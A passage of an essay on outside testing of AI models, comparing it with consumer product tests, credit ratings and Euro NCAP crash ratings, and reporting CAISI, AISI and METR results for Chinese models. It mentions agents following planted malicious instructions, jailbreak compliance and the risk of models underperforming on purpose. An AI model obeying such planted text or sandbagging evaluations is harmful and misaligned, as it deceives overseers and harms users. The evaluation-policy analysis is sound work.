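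Evaluators who test a product without its maker's consent can still lose a lot of time to a lawsuit. In 1988, Consumer Reports rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road car, "not acceptable" after it tipped up in a swerving test. Suzuki sued in 1996, arguing that the testers had altered the course after the car got through the original one. In 2002, a federal appeals court ruled that the evidence could allow a jury to find actual malice. The case was settled in 2004, after eight years. Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, paid nothing and did not retract the rating. An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing its tests in advance. CAISI did so when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, committing to a set of benchmarks before it saw the scores.

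Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar position in December 1975. A maker of ski bindings had sued Stiftung Warentest, the consumer-testing foundation that the German government set up in 1964. The court held that testers have wide latitude if they are neutral and competent, try to be objective, and use methods and draw conclusions that an expert could defend. A maker can't win merely by showing that another method was possible.

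These rulings protect honest publication, but they don't give anyone a right to obtain the product. That limit matters a great deal for software, unlike toasters, because a software seller can attach conditions to its use.

### Contracts that forbid benchmarks

In 1983, David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a comparison of database programs in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, reportedly rang DeWitt's head of department and demanded that the university fire him. Oracle then changed its licence to bar customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies copied this "DeWitt clause". Researchers began publishing results under names such as "System A", so readers could not tell which commercial databases had performed badly.

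Courts do not always uphold such terms. In 2003, a New York court ruled against Network Associates, a security software company that had told customers not to publish reviews without its consent. Since 2016, a US federal statute has voided standard contract terms that stop individual customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments. It is less clear how far the statute would help an organisation such as METR, and the statute does not oblige a company to keep serving a customer whose reviews it dislikes.

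Some vendors have dropped the clause voluntarily. The data company Databricks did so in 2021, during a public argument with a competitor about whose product was faster. A company that expects to do well in tests has good reason to let others publish the results, so keeping the clause can make customers suspicious.

### Unsolicited credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. Usually the borrower pays for the rating and shows the agency its internal accounts. But agencies have also published ratings that the borrower didn't request, using only public information. A borrower that thinks such a rating is too low can respond by sharing those accounts, so testing without consent may lead to cooperation.

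Unsolicited credit ratings tend to be lower than requested ones. Winnie Poon (2003), in *Are Unsolicited Credit Ratings Biased Downward?*, studied 265 firms in 15 countries and found a gap even after allowing for the firms' finances and the risk of lending in their countries. One explanation is that weaker firms don't ask for ratings. Another is that agencies rate more cautiously when they lack inside information. Bannier, Behr and Güttler (2010), in *Rating Opaque Borrowers*, found evidence of this caution, especially towards banks, whose condition is hard for outsiders to judge.

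A less flattering explanation is that agencies use low ratings to win business. *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2014) models this with an agency that offers a firm a rating for a fee. If the firm refuses, the agency can say nothing or publish an unsolicited rating. Investors can't observe the firm's quality directly, so they judge the agency by how its past ratings turned out.

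When a rating agency publishes an unfavourable unsolicited rating, its threat to punish firms that refuse to pay becomes more credible, so it can charge higher fees. Investors also see that the agency is willing to give bad grades, which improves its reputation. Good firms pay for their favourable ratings, so only unfavourable ones remain unsolicited. The average unsolicited rating is therefore lower than the average solicited one, even though no individual rating is unfairly low. Under some conditions, the threat benefits society, because the agency's concern for its reputation leads to stricter standards for everybody.

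Critics say that threatening to rate a company without its consent is extortion. The German reinsurer Hannover Re declined to pay the rating agency Moody's, which rated it anyway and cut its debt to "junk" in 2003, while other agencies still thought well of the company. Hannover Re's shares fell sharply. A Colorado school district accused Moody's of publishing a negative comment during a bond sale because the district had hired Moody's competitors. The courts dismissed the claim and treated the comment as protected opinion. Neither case proves that Moody's was punishing anyone, since a low rating may be the agency's honest view. But the suspicion was reasonable, because Moody's was selling the service that the borrower had refused.

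AI evaluators can avoid most of this. METR takes no payment for evaluations, and CAISI does not depend on developers' fees. A commercial testing firm that published uninvited tests of companies that had turned it down would have the same problem as Moody's. At the least, evaluators should follow the EU's rule for credit ratings, which requires agencies to label unsolicited ratings and state whether the rated firm took part. METR already labels its reports this way.

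An unsolicited test may put less pressure on an AI developer than an unsolicited credit rating puts on a borrower. A credit agency that lacks information tends to assume the worst, but an AI evaluator that lacks the developer's help tends to get less out of a model and so underestimate its danger. A developer that wants its model to look harmless can therefore benefit from staying silent. It has more reason to cooperate if the test makes the model look slow, behind its competitors or badly protected, and the tests of Chinese models have done all three.

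### Tests of Chinese open-weight models

For its first two uninvited tests of DeepSeek models, in early 2025, METR used copies hosted by another company. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) and *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) both reported no significant evidence of autonomous capabilities beyond those of existing models.

METR ran a broader test in June 2025, covering six models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. It accessed them through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting the models. It ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks and estimated the model's time horizon, the length of software task at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. The best of the six, DeepSeek-R1-0528, had a horizon of about 31 minutes, with a confidence interval of 13 to 64 minutes. OpenAI's o3, released six weeks before that model, had a horizon of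 92 minutes.

METR spent only about one working day trying to get the best performance out of each model, less than it had spent on some others. Unreliable hosting prevented it from giving one Qwen model a larger budget. It also warned that its set-up could not be relied on to detect a model that underperformed on purpose. These are real weaknesses, but later tests by other evaluators found gaps broadly similar to METR's estimate, which put DeepSeek roughly half a year behind the frontier.

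CAISI began publishing its own tests in September 2025, after the White House directed it to evaluate frontier models from China. It compared three DeepSeek models with four US ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's training, the same model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

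Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release. But the model solved 40 per cent of the Cybench hacking challenges, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a method from school testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

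pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model has an even chance at a task exactly as difficult as it is capable. CAISI finds the values that best fit the actual results and converts them to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind US models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures had placed it level with US models about two months old. The two models scored similarly on well-known mathematics tests (97 and 100 per cent on one of them), but on PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44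 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The private result is probably the better guide, because a developer cannot train its model on questions the developer has never seen.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, by downloading the weights and running them on servers it rented. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking questions but, in ten tests, never refused to help build a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. Z.ai had published no results on hacking or safeguards, so CAISI, working without the company's consent, supplied the first public figures of this kind.

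In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AISI separately tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. Each short task tests one hacking skill, while the cyber ranges require a long attack. The table compares AISI's results with those of CAISI and METR.

| Model | Evaluator | What it measured | US models of similar ability | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | METR, June 2025 | Autonomous software work | Frontier models of late 2024 | Half a year |
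| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | Five subjects combined | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | All subjects combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
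| GLM-5.2 | AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The agreement between CAISI's and AISI's findings is useful because CAISI has a stake in the outcome. In the announcement of its first DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, declared that "American AI dominates". The centre has been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties both assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. A Chinese developer could fairly ask whether such a body would announce that a Chinese model was ahead. But CAISI publishes its methods, anyone can download the same weights, and Britain's AISI got much the same result on hacking using its own tests.

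The most recent full results concern Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot opened the model to customers on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators judged Kimi K3 able to attack small, weakly defended companies once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results do not show that the model could break into a well-run company.

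The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed institute, has also tested Chinese models. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), and rated nine of them "medium risk". But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of CAICT's published results are anonymised. Developers have little to worry about from anonymous results, just as database makers had little to worry about when their products were called "System A".

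It is hard to tell whether any of this has made developers more cooperative. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai warned in August 2026 that its next model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. CAISI had published its findings on GLM-5.2 four weeks earlier. Z.ai may have noticed them, but the new model's abilities are enough to explain the delay, and testing its own model is not the same as inviting an outsider to test it.

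### Models and information that testers cannot reach

Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model, read its log-probabilities and inspect its activations without the developer's consent. This is more access than cooperative closed developers usually allow. CAISI did not use all of it on GLM-5.2. It left the model's trained refusals in place, although methods for removing them from open-weight models are well known. A determined attacker might therefore get more out of the model than CAISI did.

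Testers working without the developer's consent lack information. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had published for the purpose. If Z.ai had not published the prompt, its model would have received the lower score, and nobody outside the company would have known why. CAISI guards against its own mistakes by first reproducing some of the developer's published results, but this works only if the developer has published some. Testers also cannot see the training data or internal test reports.

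A test of open weights also usually comes too late, because nobody can recall a file that people have already copied. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment a month after Z.ai released the model. As the Kimi K3 test showed, evaluators can partly avoid this problem if a developer sells access to a model for a few weeks before releasing the weights. They can test the hosted version and warn people while the developer can still decide against releasing them. The Kimi K3 test was shallower, though, because the hosting arrangements limited the evaluators to a selection of their cyber tests.

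The problem is worse for closed models, because an ordinary customer gets the model with its safeguards on. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed US models, it tested the US models with their system-level safeguards disabled, which an anonymous customer can't arrange. Testing through a customer account is useful for showing what the public can extract from the product, but it can't show what the model could do if somebody stole it, found a new jailbreak or used it inside the company.

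The developer can also ban an evaluator's account. In 2024, the artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney had banned him after he showed that its image model could produce near-copies of film stills. Even a well-meaning developer may ban an evaluator by accident, because testing for dangerous capabilities involves sending the sort of prompts that the company's monitoring should catch.

Without the developer's consent, outsiders cannot test a model that has not been released. That is probably why the US government was asking Meta for an agreement in 2026 instead of opening an account. What uninvited testers can do also depends on whether the developer publishes the model's weights. In a November 2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute listed only Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as having made the weights of a frontier model public. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba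 had published the weights of weaker models, but testing those reveals little about their frontier models. A developer that dislikes uninvited tests can keep its next model's weights private, and making the tests more embarrassing could encourage this. That would be unfortunate, although keeping a dangerous model's weights private also has obvious benefits.

### A safe harbour for testers

Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that developers offer outside researchers legal and technical safe harbours. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith and disclose what they find responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts for it. The proposal borrows from computer security, where many companies promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws and report them properly. Bommasani, Singer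 and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also supported safe harbours for third-party evaluators, as a way of learning more than developers choose to disclose.

The main objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. A company can't easily tell whether someone asking about nerve agents is a researcher or a criminal. The technical promise therefore needs a registration system, perhaps with universities or another independent body vouching for researchers, and a way to appeal bans. The legal promise is easier to make because a court can examine what the person did afterwards, and the promise would not protect a criminal who used the answers to hurt somebody.

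Such a promise is also voluntary, and the companies that most need outside testing are the least likely to make one. A legislature could instead protect good-faith testers by statute and void contract terms that stop them from publishing, including any DeWitt clause for AI. This would be cheap and would help academics and small groups that can't afford a lawsuit. It would help less in the hardest cases, because protection from lawsuits doesn't switch off a classifier or open an unreleased model. In 2024, the US Copyright Office rejected a proposed exemption for AI safety research, partly because it thought the researchers' main problem was the companies' control of their own platforms, not copyright law.

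### Presuming the worst about what nobody can measure

Another approach is to let developers refuse testing but assume the worst about whatever could not be tested. If a developer will not let outsiders measure whether its model can help make a biological weapon, a regulator or rating body could treat the model as though it can, and expect the safeguards that such a model would need. Euro NCAP does something similar. When one of its members is paying for the test and the maker does not supply required data, the car gets no score for that part of the assessment. If Euro NCAP can't test the seats for whiplash protection at all, the whiplash score is zero.

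The earlier inequality for a self-interested developer, G + R > C + pL, shows how much this could change. Suppose that R, the cost of refusing, is a fraction q of L, the loss from a damaging finding, so that R = qL. The developer then submits when the probability p of such a finding is low enough that

p < q + (G − C)/L

In the earlier invented example, the gain G was 5, the test's cost C was 2 and L was 30, so the last term is 0.1. With no presumption, q is zero, and only developers that think the chance of a damaging finding is below 10 per cent submit. If refusing harms a developer half as much as a damaging finding would, those with up to a 60 per cent chance submit. If refusing harms them as much as a damaging finding would, all developers submit, including those certain to fail, because they can at least benefit from what they learn from the test.

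The presumption would need limits. A small company with a weak model should not have to prove that the model can't cause a catastrophe. An uninvited test through an ordinary account could show that a model is far below the frontier, which would exempt it. The presumption also should not apply when no qualified evaluator is available, or when the developer has offered secure access and the evaluator has turned it down. It should cover one capability at a time, as Euro NCAP's zeros do, so that a company that refuses a biology test keeps credit for a good cyber test.

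A developer might also benefit from the presumption, since an official presumption that a model can break into banks could help sell it as a security product. The presumption therefore has to concern the danger that remains after safeguards are taken into account, and it has to penalize the developer, such as through a lower published grade, a lost contract or a delayed release.

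## Public safety ratings

A low rating puts pressure on a company only if customers, staff or regulators act on it. Before 1997, car buyers in Europe could not compare cars on safety, because nobody published the results of the basic crash tests that new cars had to pass before going on sale. Euro NCAP began publishing star ratings that year. Car makers attacked the ratings at first, but within a few years some were advertising their stars.

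### The Rover 100 and the first stars

Euro NCAP released its first results, for seven small hatchbacks, on 4 February 1997. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017) lists the scores. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars out of four. The Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Vauxhall Corsa and Renault Clio got two, and the Rover 100, a top seller, got one.

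Each model went through two crashes. In the frontal test, the car hit a barrier at 40 mph with 40 per cent of its front. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* explains that this imitated the deadliest kind of head-on crash at the time, in which two cars only partly overlap. In the side test, according to the AA, a British motoring organisation, a trolley with a deformable front hit the driver's door of a stationary car at 30 mph. A car could earn up to 16 points for the frontal crash and 18 for the side crash. It got one star for fewer than 8 points and another for every further 8, up to a maximum of four stars until spring 2000.

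In the frontal test, the driver's door of the Rover split apart, the windscreen pillar moved back 488 millimetres and the steering wheel moved back 312 (Euro NCAP, 1997). Testers needed tools to open the door. Euro NCAP thought "a little improvement" would have earned the car a second star. But its sales collapsed, according to the car magazine Evo, and Rover withdrew it six months after the results came out, while the two-star cars stayed on sale.

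Car makers called the tests unfair. According to the AA, they claimed that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass and that nobody could make a four-star car. Five months later, Volvo's S40 got four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so. Euro NCAP (1997) found that the S40's windscreen pillar had moved back 48 millimetres, a tenth as far as the Rover's. *What Car?* credits the Volvo V40 instead and gives the original maximum as five stars, but Euro NCAP's record names the S40.

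Euro NCAP added a fifth star in early 2000. To earn it, a car also had to do well in a new pole-impact test of head protection, Just Auto reported. Renault's new Laguna came close in its first tests. According to Euro NCAP (2001), the result spurred Renault to retune the seat belts and side airbags, and Euro NCAP agreed to test the car again. In March 2001 the Laguna became the first five-star car.

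Carsales reported that car makers in Australia had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to mention NCAP results, because a company with one good result might get a bad one next time. Renault's Australian branch broke the agreement to promote the Laguna. By November 2002 Renault had three five-star cars, including the Megane II, the first small car to earn five stars, according to GoAuto's *Renault's Megane II adds safety prize to Euro COTY award* (2002). Renault showed that the top score was worth advertising, after the Volvo had shown that four stars were possible.

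By 2017, nine in ten new cars sold in Europe had a Euro NCAP rating. Euro NCAP had spent over €160 million to produce about 630 ratings, or roughly €250,000 each, not counting the cost of the cars. It estimated that more than 78,000 lives had been saved. This estimate should be treated with caution because cars were also improving for other reasons, including stricter European crash law. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, considers the programme's net effect hard to quantify.

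### Whether stars predict injuries

A star rating would be little use if it only showed how well a car hits a barrier. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, checked the stars against police reports of two-car crashes in Sweden between January 1994 and March 2000. Comparing the two drivers in the same crash largely controls for how violent the crash was. For each star level, they calculated

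R = (x₁ + x₂)/(x₁ + x₃)

where x₁ is the number of crashes that injured both drivers, x₂ the number that injured only the driver of the car under study, and x₃ the number that injured only the other driver. A lower R means a safer car. For three-star cars, counting only severe and fatal injuries, the numbers were 68, 59 and 140, so R was 127/208, or 0.61. For two-star cars it was 0.92.

Some of that difference came from weight, since the heavier car in a collision changes speed less. Lie and Tingvall estimated that every 100 kilograms changed the risk by 7 per cent. After they removed the effect of weight, R was 0.89 for two-star cars, 0.75 for three-star cars and 0.70 for four-star cars. A line through the results fell by about 0.12 per star. They concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30 per cent safer than those with two stars or no rating. The stars made no clear difference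 to minor injuries.

The sample of top-rated cars was small, with only 59 severe or fatal crashes involving four-star cars. Lie and Tingvall also warned that the pattern might not hold for individual models. Companies that care about safety tend to do well in the tests, but a car designed only for the tests might do worse on the road.

Kullgren and co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 2010, using police and insurance data on cars with up to five stars. Compared with two-star cars, five-star cars had a 10 per cent lower risk of any injury, a 23 per cent lower risk of serious or fatal injury, and a 68 per cent lower risk of death (plus or minus 32 percentage points).

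Careful drivers may prefer highly rated cars, which would make the cars look safer than they are. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) argues that comparing two drivers in the same crash removes only part of this bias, because a fast or aggressive driver's car may hit something else after the first collision. The paper compares cars on either side of a rating threshold. The physical danger should change smoothly as the crash measurements get worse, so a sudden jump in deaths at the threshold probably reflects who buys the cars. The paper found that this bias remained important in two-car studies. The true benefit of a star may therefore be smaller than the Swedish figures suggest, but it is unlikely to be zero. US evidence also suggests a benefit. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated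 "good" in one frontal test were 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor".

### Whether ratings sell cars

Honest John's *Have Euro NCAP ratings had their day?* (2024) reported a British survey in which fewer than one in five new-car buyers checked safety ratings. Most people assumed that any new car would be safe.

Ratings can still affect sales. In *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, Duong and Scott (2025) used new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019 to estimate the effect of IIHS's Top Safety Pick award. A safe car may sell well because it is also well made. To separate the award's effect from the car's quality, they relied on IIHS changing its criteria most years, so two cars with the same crash results can differ in whether they get the award. Winning it raised a model's sales by about 11 per cent, including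 the effect of makers and dealers advertising the award.

Bad publicity seems to have less effect than good publicity. Pruitt and Hoffer (2004), in *Crash Test Dummies?*, found that neither market shares nor share prices moved when the US television programme *Dateline* broadcast IIHS crash tests. After IIHS introduced a new frontal test in 2012, US Volvo dealers reported selling 41 per cent more of the top-rated S60 the following week than the week before. When IIHS rated the Jeep Patriot "poor" in 2013, dealers reported only a slight fall in sales. These are dealers' reports over very short periods, but they fit the other evidence. Manufacturers have a reason to publicise good ratings but not bad ones.

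The Rover 100 is the obvious exception, but it is a single case, and the first results may have been unusually shocking. If ratings mostly reward winners, they will do more to make good companies compete than to persuade a reluctant developer to submit to evaluation.

Manufacturers may also respond before buyers do. Car companies substantially redesigned more models than usual in 1995, when IIHS started a crash test it had announced in advance. Fewer than 20 per cent of the vehicles tested that year earned a "good" rating, but by 2012 nearly all did, according to Collision Repair Magazine's *Small Overlap, Big Difference*.

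### A car maker that does not chase stars

Dacia, the Renault group's budget brand, has decided that its customers don't want to pay for more Euro NCAP stars. Its Sandero got two, partly because of its limited automatic emergency braking. "We are not chasing Euro NCAP stars," the company said in Autocar's *Dacia to keep car prices low by avoiding "useless" features*. Auto Express' *One-star Euro NCAP rating for new Dacia Jogger doesn’t faze manufacturer* reported that Dacia kept to this policy when its seven-seat Jogger got one star. The policy doesn't seem to have hurt its sales. The Sandero was Europe's best-selling car in 2025, with 237,461 sold, according to Inovev's *The Dacia Sandero remains the best-selling car in Europe in 2025*.

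A simple calculation shows why this can make sense. Suppose a better rating would raise sales by a fraction s, the maker earns a profit m on each car, and the improvement would add c to the cost of each car. The improvement pays if

(1 + s)(m − c) > m, or c < ms/(1 + s)

If s is 11 per cent, as in Texas, and m is a hypothetical €1,000, the maker can profitably spend up to €99 per car. If customers don't respond to stars, s is zero and no improvement is profitable.

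In December 2021, Euro NCAP tried to shame the Renault group with *Renault Laguna's Legacy Ruined as ZOE and Spring Debase Electric Car Safety*, which gave Dacia's electric Spring one star and Renault's electric ZOE none. Renault had replaced a ZOE airbag that protected the head and chest with one that protected only the chest. By 2024, Euro NCAP was listing Renault among the brands that believed their customers valued safety, while Dacia's head still said "We are not chasing the stars" in Autocar's *Euro NCAP standards threatening small, affordable cars*. One group can evidently sell safety to customers who will pay for it and cheaper cars to the rest.

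Dacia is still not a holdout, since Euro NCAP rates its cars and buyers can see the results. Euro NCAP's technical director, quoted by Smy in *Safety tech not making new cars too expensive, says Euro NCAP*, says that Dacia aims for three stars and that a three-star car is significantly better than the law requires. Ratings can therefore reach nearly complete coverage without persuading every company to aim for the top. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) considers that inadequate. In *Europe's car safety framework needs 'overhaul'* (2016), ETSC found that only about half of the new vehicles sold in 2013 had five stars and blamed too much reliance on a voluntary programme.

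### Whether the same argument works for AI

The argument that ratings will improve a product without anyone forcing its maker has four premises:

1. The test measures a real danger.
2. People can compare the results.
3. Buyers care about the results.
4. A bad result costs the maker more than fixing the problem.

For cars, the evidence for the first two is good. The other two hold for many makers but fail for Dacia.

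Showing that an AI test measures real danger is much harder than showing that a crash test does. Crashes happen every day, yet Lie and Tingvall still needed six years of Swedish police reports to collect 59 severe or fatal crashes involving four-star cars. Nobody can check a biological-weapons evaluation this way, because there have not been many AI-assisted biological attacks. Checking hacking evaluations is more promising because attacks are common enough to count, but investigators would have to find out which model the attackers used. Until such checks are possible, a rating of dangerous capabilities depends on expert judgement about which tests matter. That judgement may be right, but it is weaker support than Euro NCAP had for its ratings by 2002.

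Models can be compared if one evaluator runs the same tests on all of them with similar effort. CAISI and AISI have done this for some open-weight models and their US competitors. Companies' own results are harder to compare because companies use different tests and elicitation methods. A developer may also replace a model before a twice-yearly rating comes out, whereas cars stay on sale for years.

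No study seems to have measured whether safety grades affect sales of AI products. The evidence from car safety ratings suggests that few customers would look them up and that a grade would matter mainly if a company could advertise it. Potential recruits and regulators may care more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessment when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. This is plausible for AI because frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom worry about safety. Grades would put less pressure on a company whose staff are not worried.

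Admitting an outside evaluator takes some staff time and causes a little delay, so even a modest reputational benefit might justify it. Holding back a dangerous model while competitors sell theirs could hurt a company far more than a bad rating would. Ratings are therefore better suited to getting a company to accept a test than to making it act on an alarming result.

### Harm to buyers and harm to others

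A buyer who chooses a car with a five-star safety rating is mainly protecting themselves and their family. The harm from a dangerous AI model would fall mostly on people who never bought it, such as patients at a hospital that hackers attack with the model's help. A selfish customer therefore has little reason to pay for a model that is less useful to criminals.

Cars pose a version of this problem too, because they hit pedestrians. None of the first seven cars that Euro NCAP tested got more than two stars for protecting pedestrians. The Laguna got five stars for protecting its occupants, but Euro NCAP called its front "unforgiving". Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues show in *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP* that pedestrian ratings barely moved between 1997 and 2007. In 2009 Euro NCAP began counting pedestrian protection towards a car's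 overall rating, so a maker that wanted to advertise five stars had to protect pedestrians as well as occupants. Pedestrian scores then rose, though the new rating probably wasn't the only cause, because regulation was also pushing makers to design fronts that were safer for pedestrians.

Giving car buyers more accurate safety information can make other people less safe. A heavy car protects its occupants but endangers everyone it hits. Duong and Scott cite estimates that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the risk of death in the other car by up to 47 per cent. US crash ratings ignore weight, which makes them a less accurate guide to the buyer's own risk. Duong and Scott calculate that including weight would push buyers towards heavier cars and cause further deaths, at a cost of up to $215 million.

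A public ranking of AI models by hacking ability could advertise the most capable ones to criminals as well as software companies. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

Like the presumption of danger for untested models, a rating should therefore count only the danger that remains after safeguards. The rating body could also follow Euro NCAP and give one overall grade that covers both harm to strangers and problems that customers do care about. For example, a business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants to know whether the agent will delete them or obey malicious instructions hidden in an email. A company that wanted to advertise a high grade would then have to deal with these problems as well as misuse by criminals.

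This would work less well with expert customers. A bank's security team would probably ignore the overall grade and read the scores that interested it. Some buyers may prefer a model with few restrictions. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI has committed to deploying its systems for military use "without ideological constraints", which suggests the company sees a market for such models.

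### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's index is the nearest thing to a star rating for AI companies. It comes out twice a year and grades companies, not individual models. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. Seven experts graded the areas they knew about, judging companies against an absolute standard and deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area and then averaged the six areas.

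| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | No |
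| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | No |

OpenAI gets a C+ in the index's text but a C in its tables. The C fits the other grades, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and the institute seems to round down. Anthropic likewise missed a B- by 0.04. Because such small differences can change a letter grade, the scores are worth reading too. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in car ratings. In their simulation, replacing broad grades with a continuous score led buyers to choose safer cars and cut US road deaths by 7.4 per cent, or about 1,850 a year.

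Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The changes in rank look larger than the changes in grade. In the winter edition, both companies had a D, as did Z.ai and DeepSeek, so a small improvement could move Meta past several competitors.

Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and run more internal and external evaluations, but the experts still criticised it for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging the company.

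xAI failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the index began. The experts found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment. They also cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors. So the F reflects both missing information and known harm, and the letter alone doesn't show how much of each.

Euro NCAP could crash-test a Rover without the company's cooperation. The institute, by contrast, relies mainly on what companies publish, cannot verify most of it, and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It acknowledges that this makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor safety. An F for not disclosing information may be a fair penalty, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous a company's models are.

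The index also gives little weight to outside testing. Testing by outsiders before release is one of six indicators in risk assessment, which is one of six areas. If the experts weighted the indicators equally, going from an F to an A on that indicator would add 4.0/36, or about 0.11, to a company's overall score. That would raise xAI to a D-, but DeepSeek and Mistral would still have an F. To persuade holdouts, a rating body could publish a separate grade for outside testing, or cap the overall grade at D for any company that did not allow it.

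### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

The non-profit SaferAI rates the safety frameworks in which companies say how they will manage severe risks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from AI and older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

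These low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. This answers the complaint that the standard is impossible, much as Volvo's four-star car did, but less decisively, because no AI company has yet combined all those practices in one framework.

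The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best practices would score 75 per cent and the median company scored 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Appointing an auditor requires no scientific breakthrough, so a bad score here could plausibly lead to a quick improvement.

SaferAI scores companies on what they promise rather than what they do, so a company could score well and break its promises, or score badly despite taking precautions it never wrote down. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rank Anthropic first, but their rankings are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for its own grades on safety frameworks.

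### Whether a grade has changed a company's conduct

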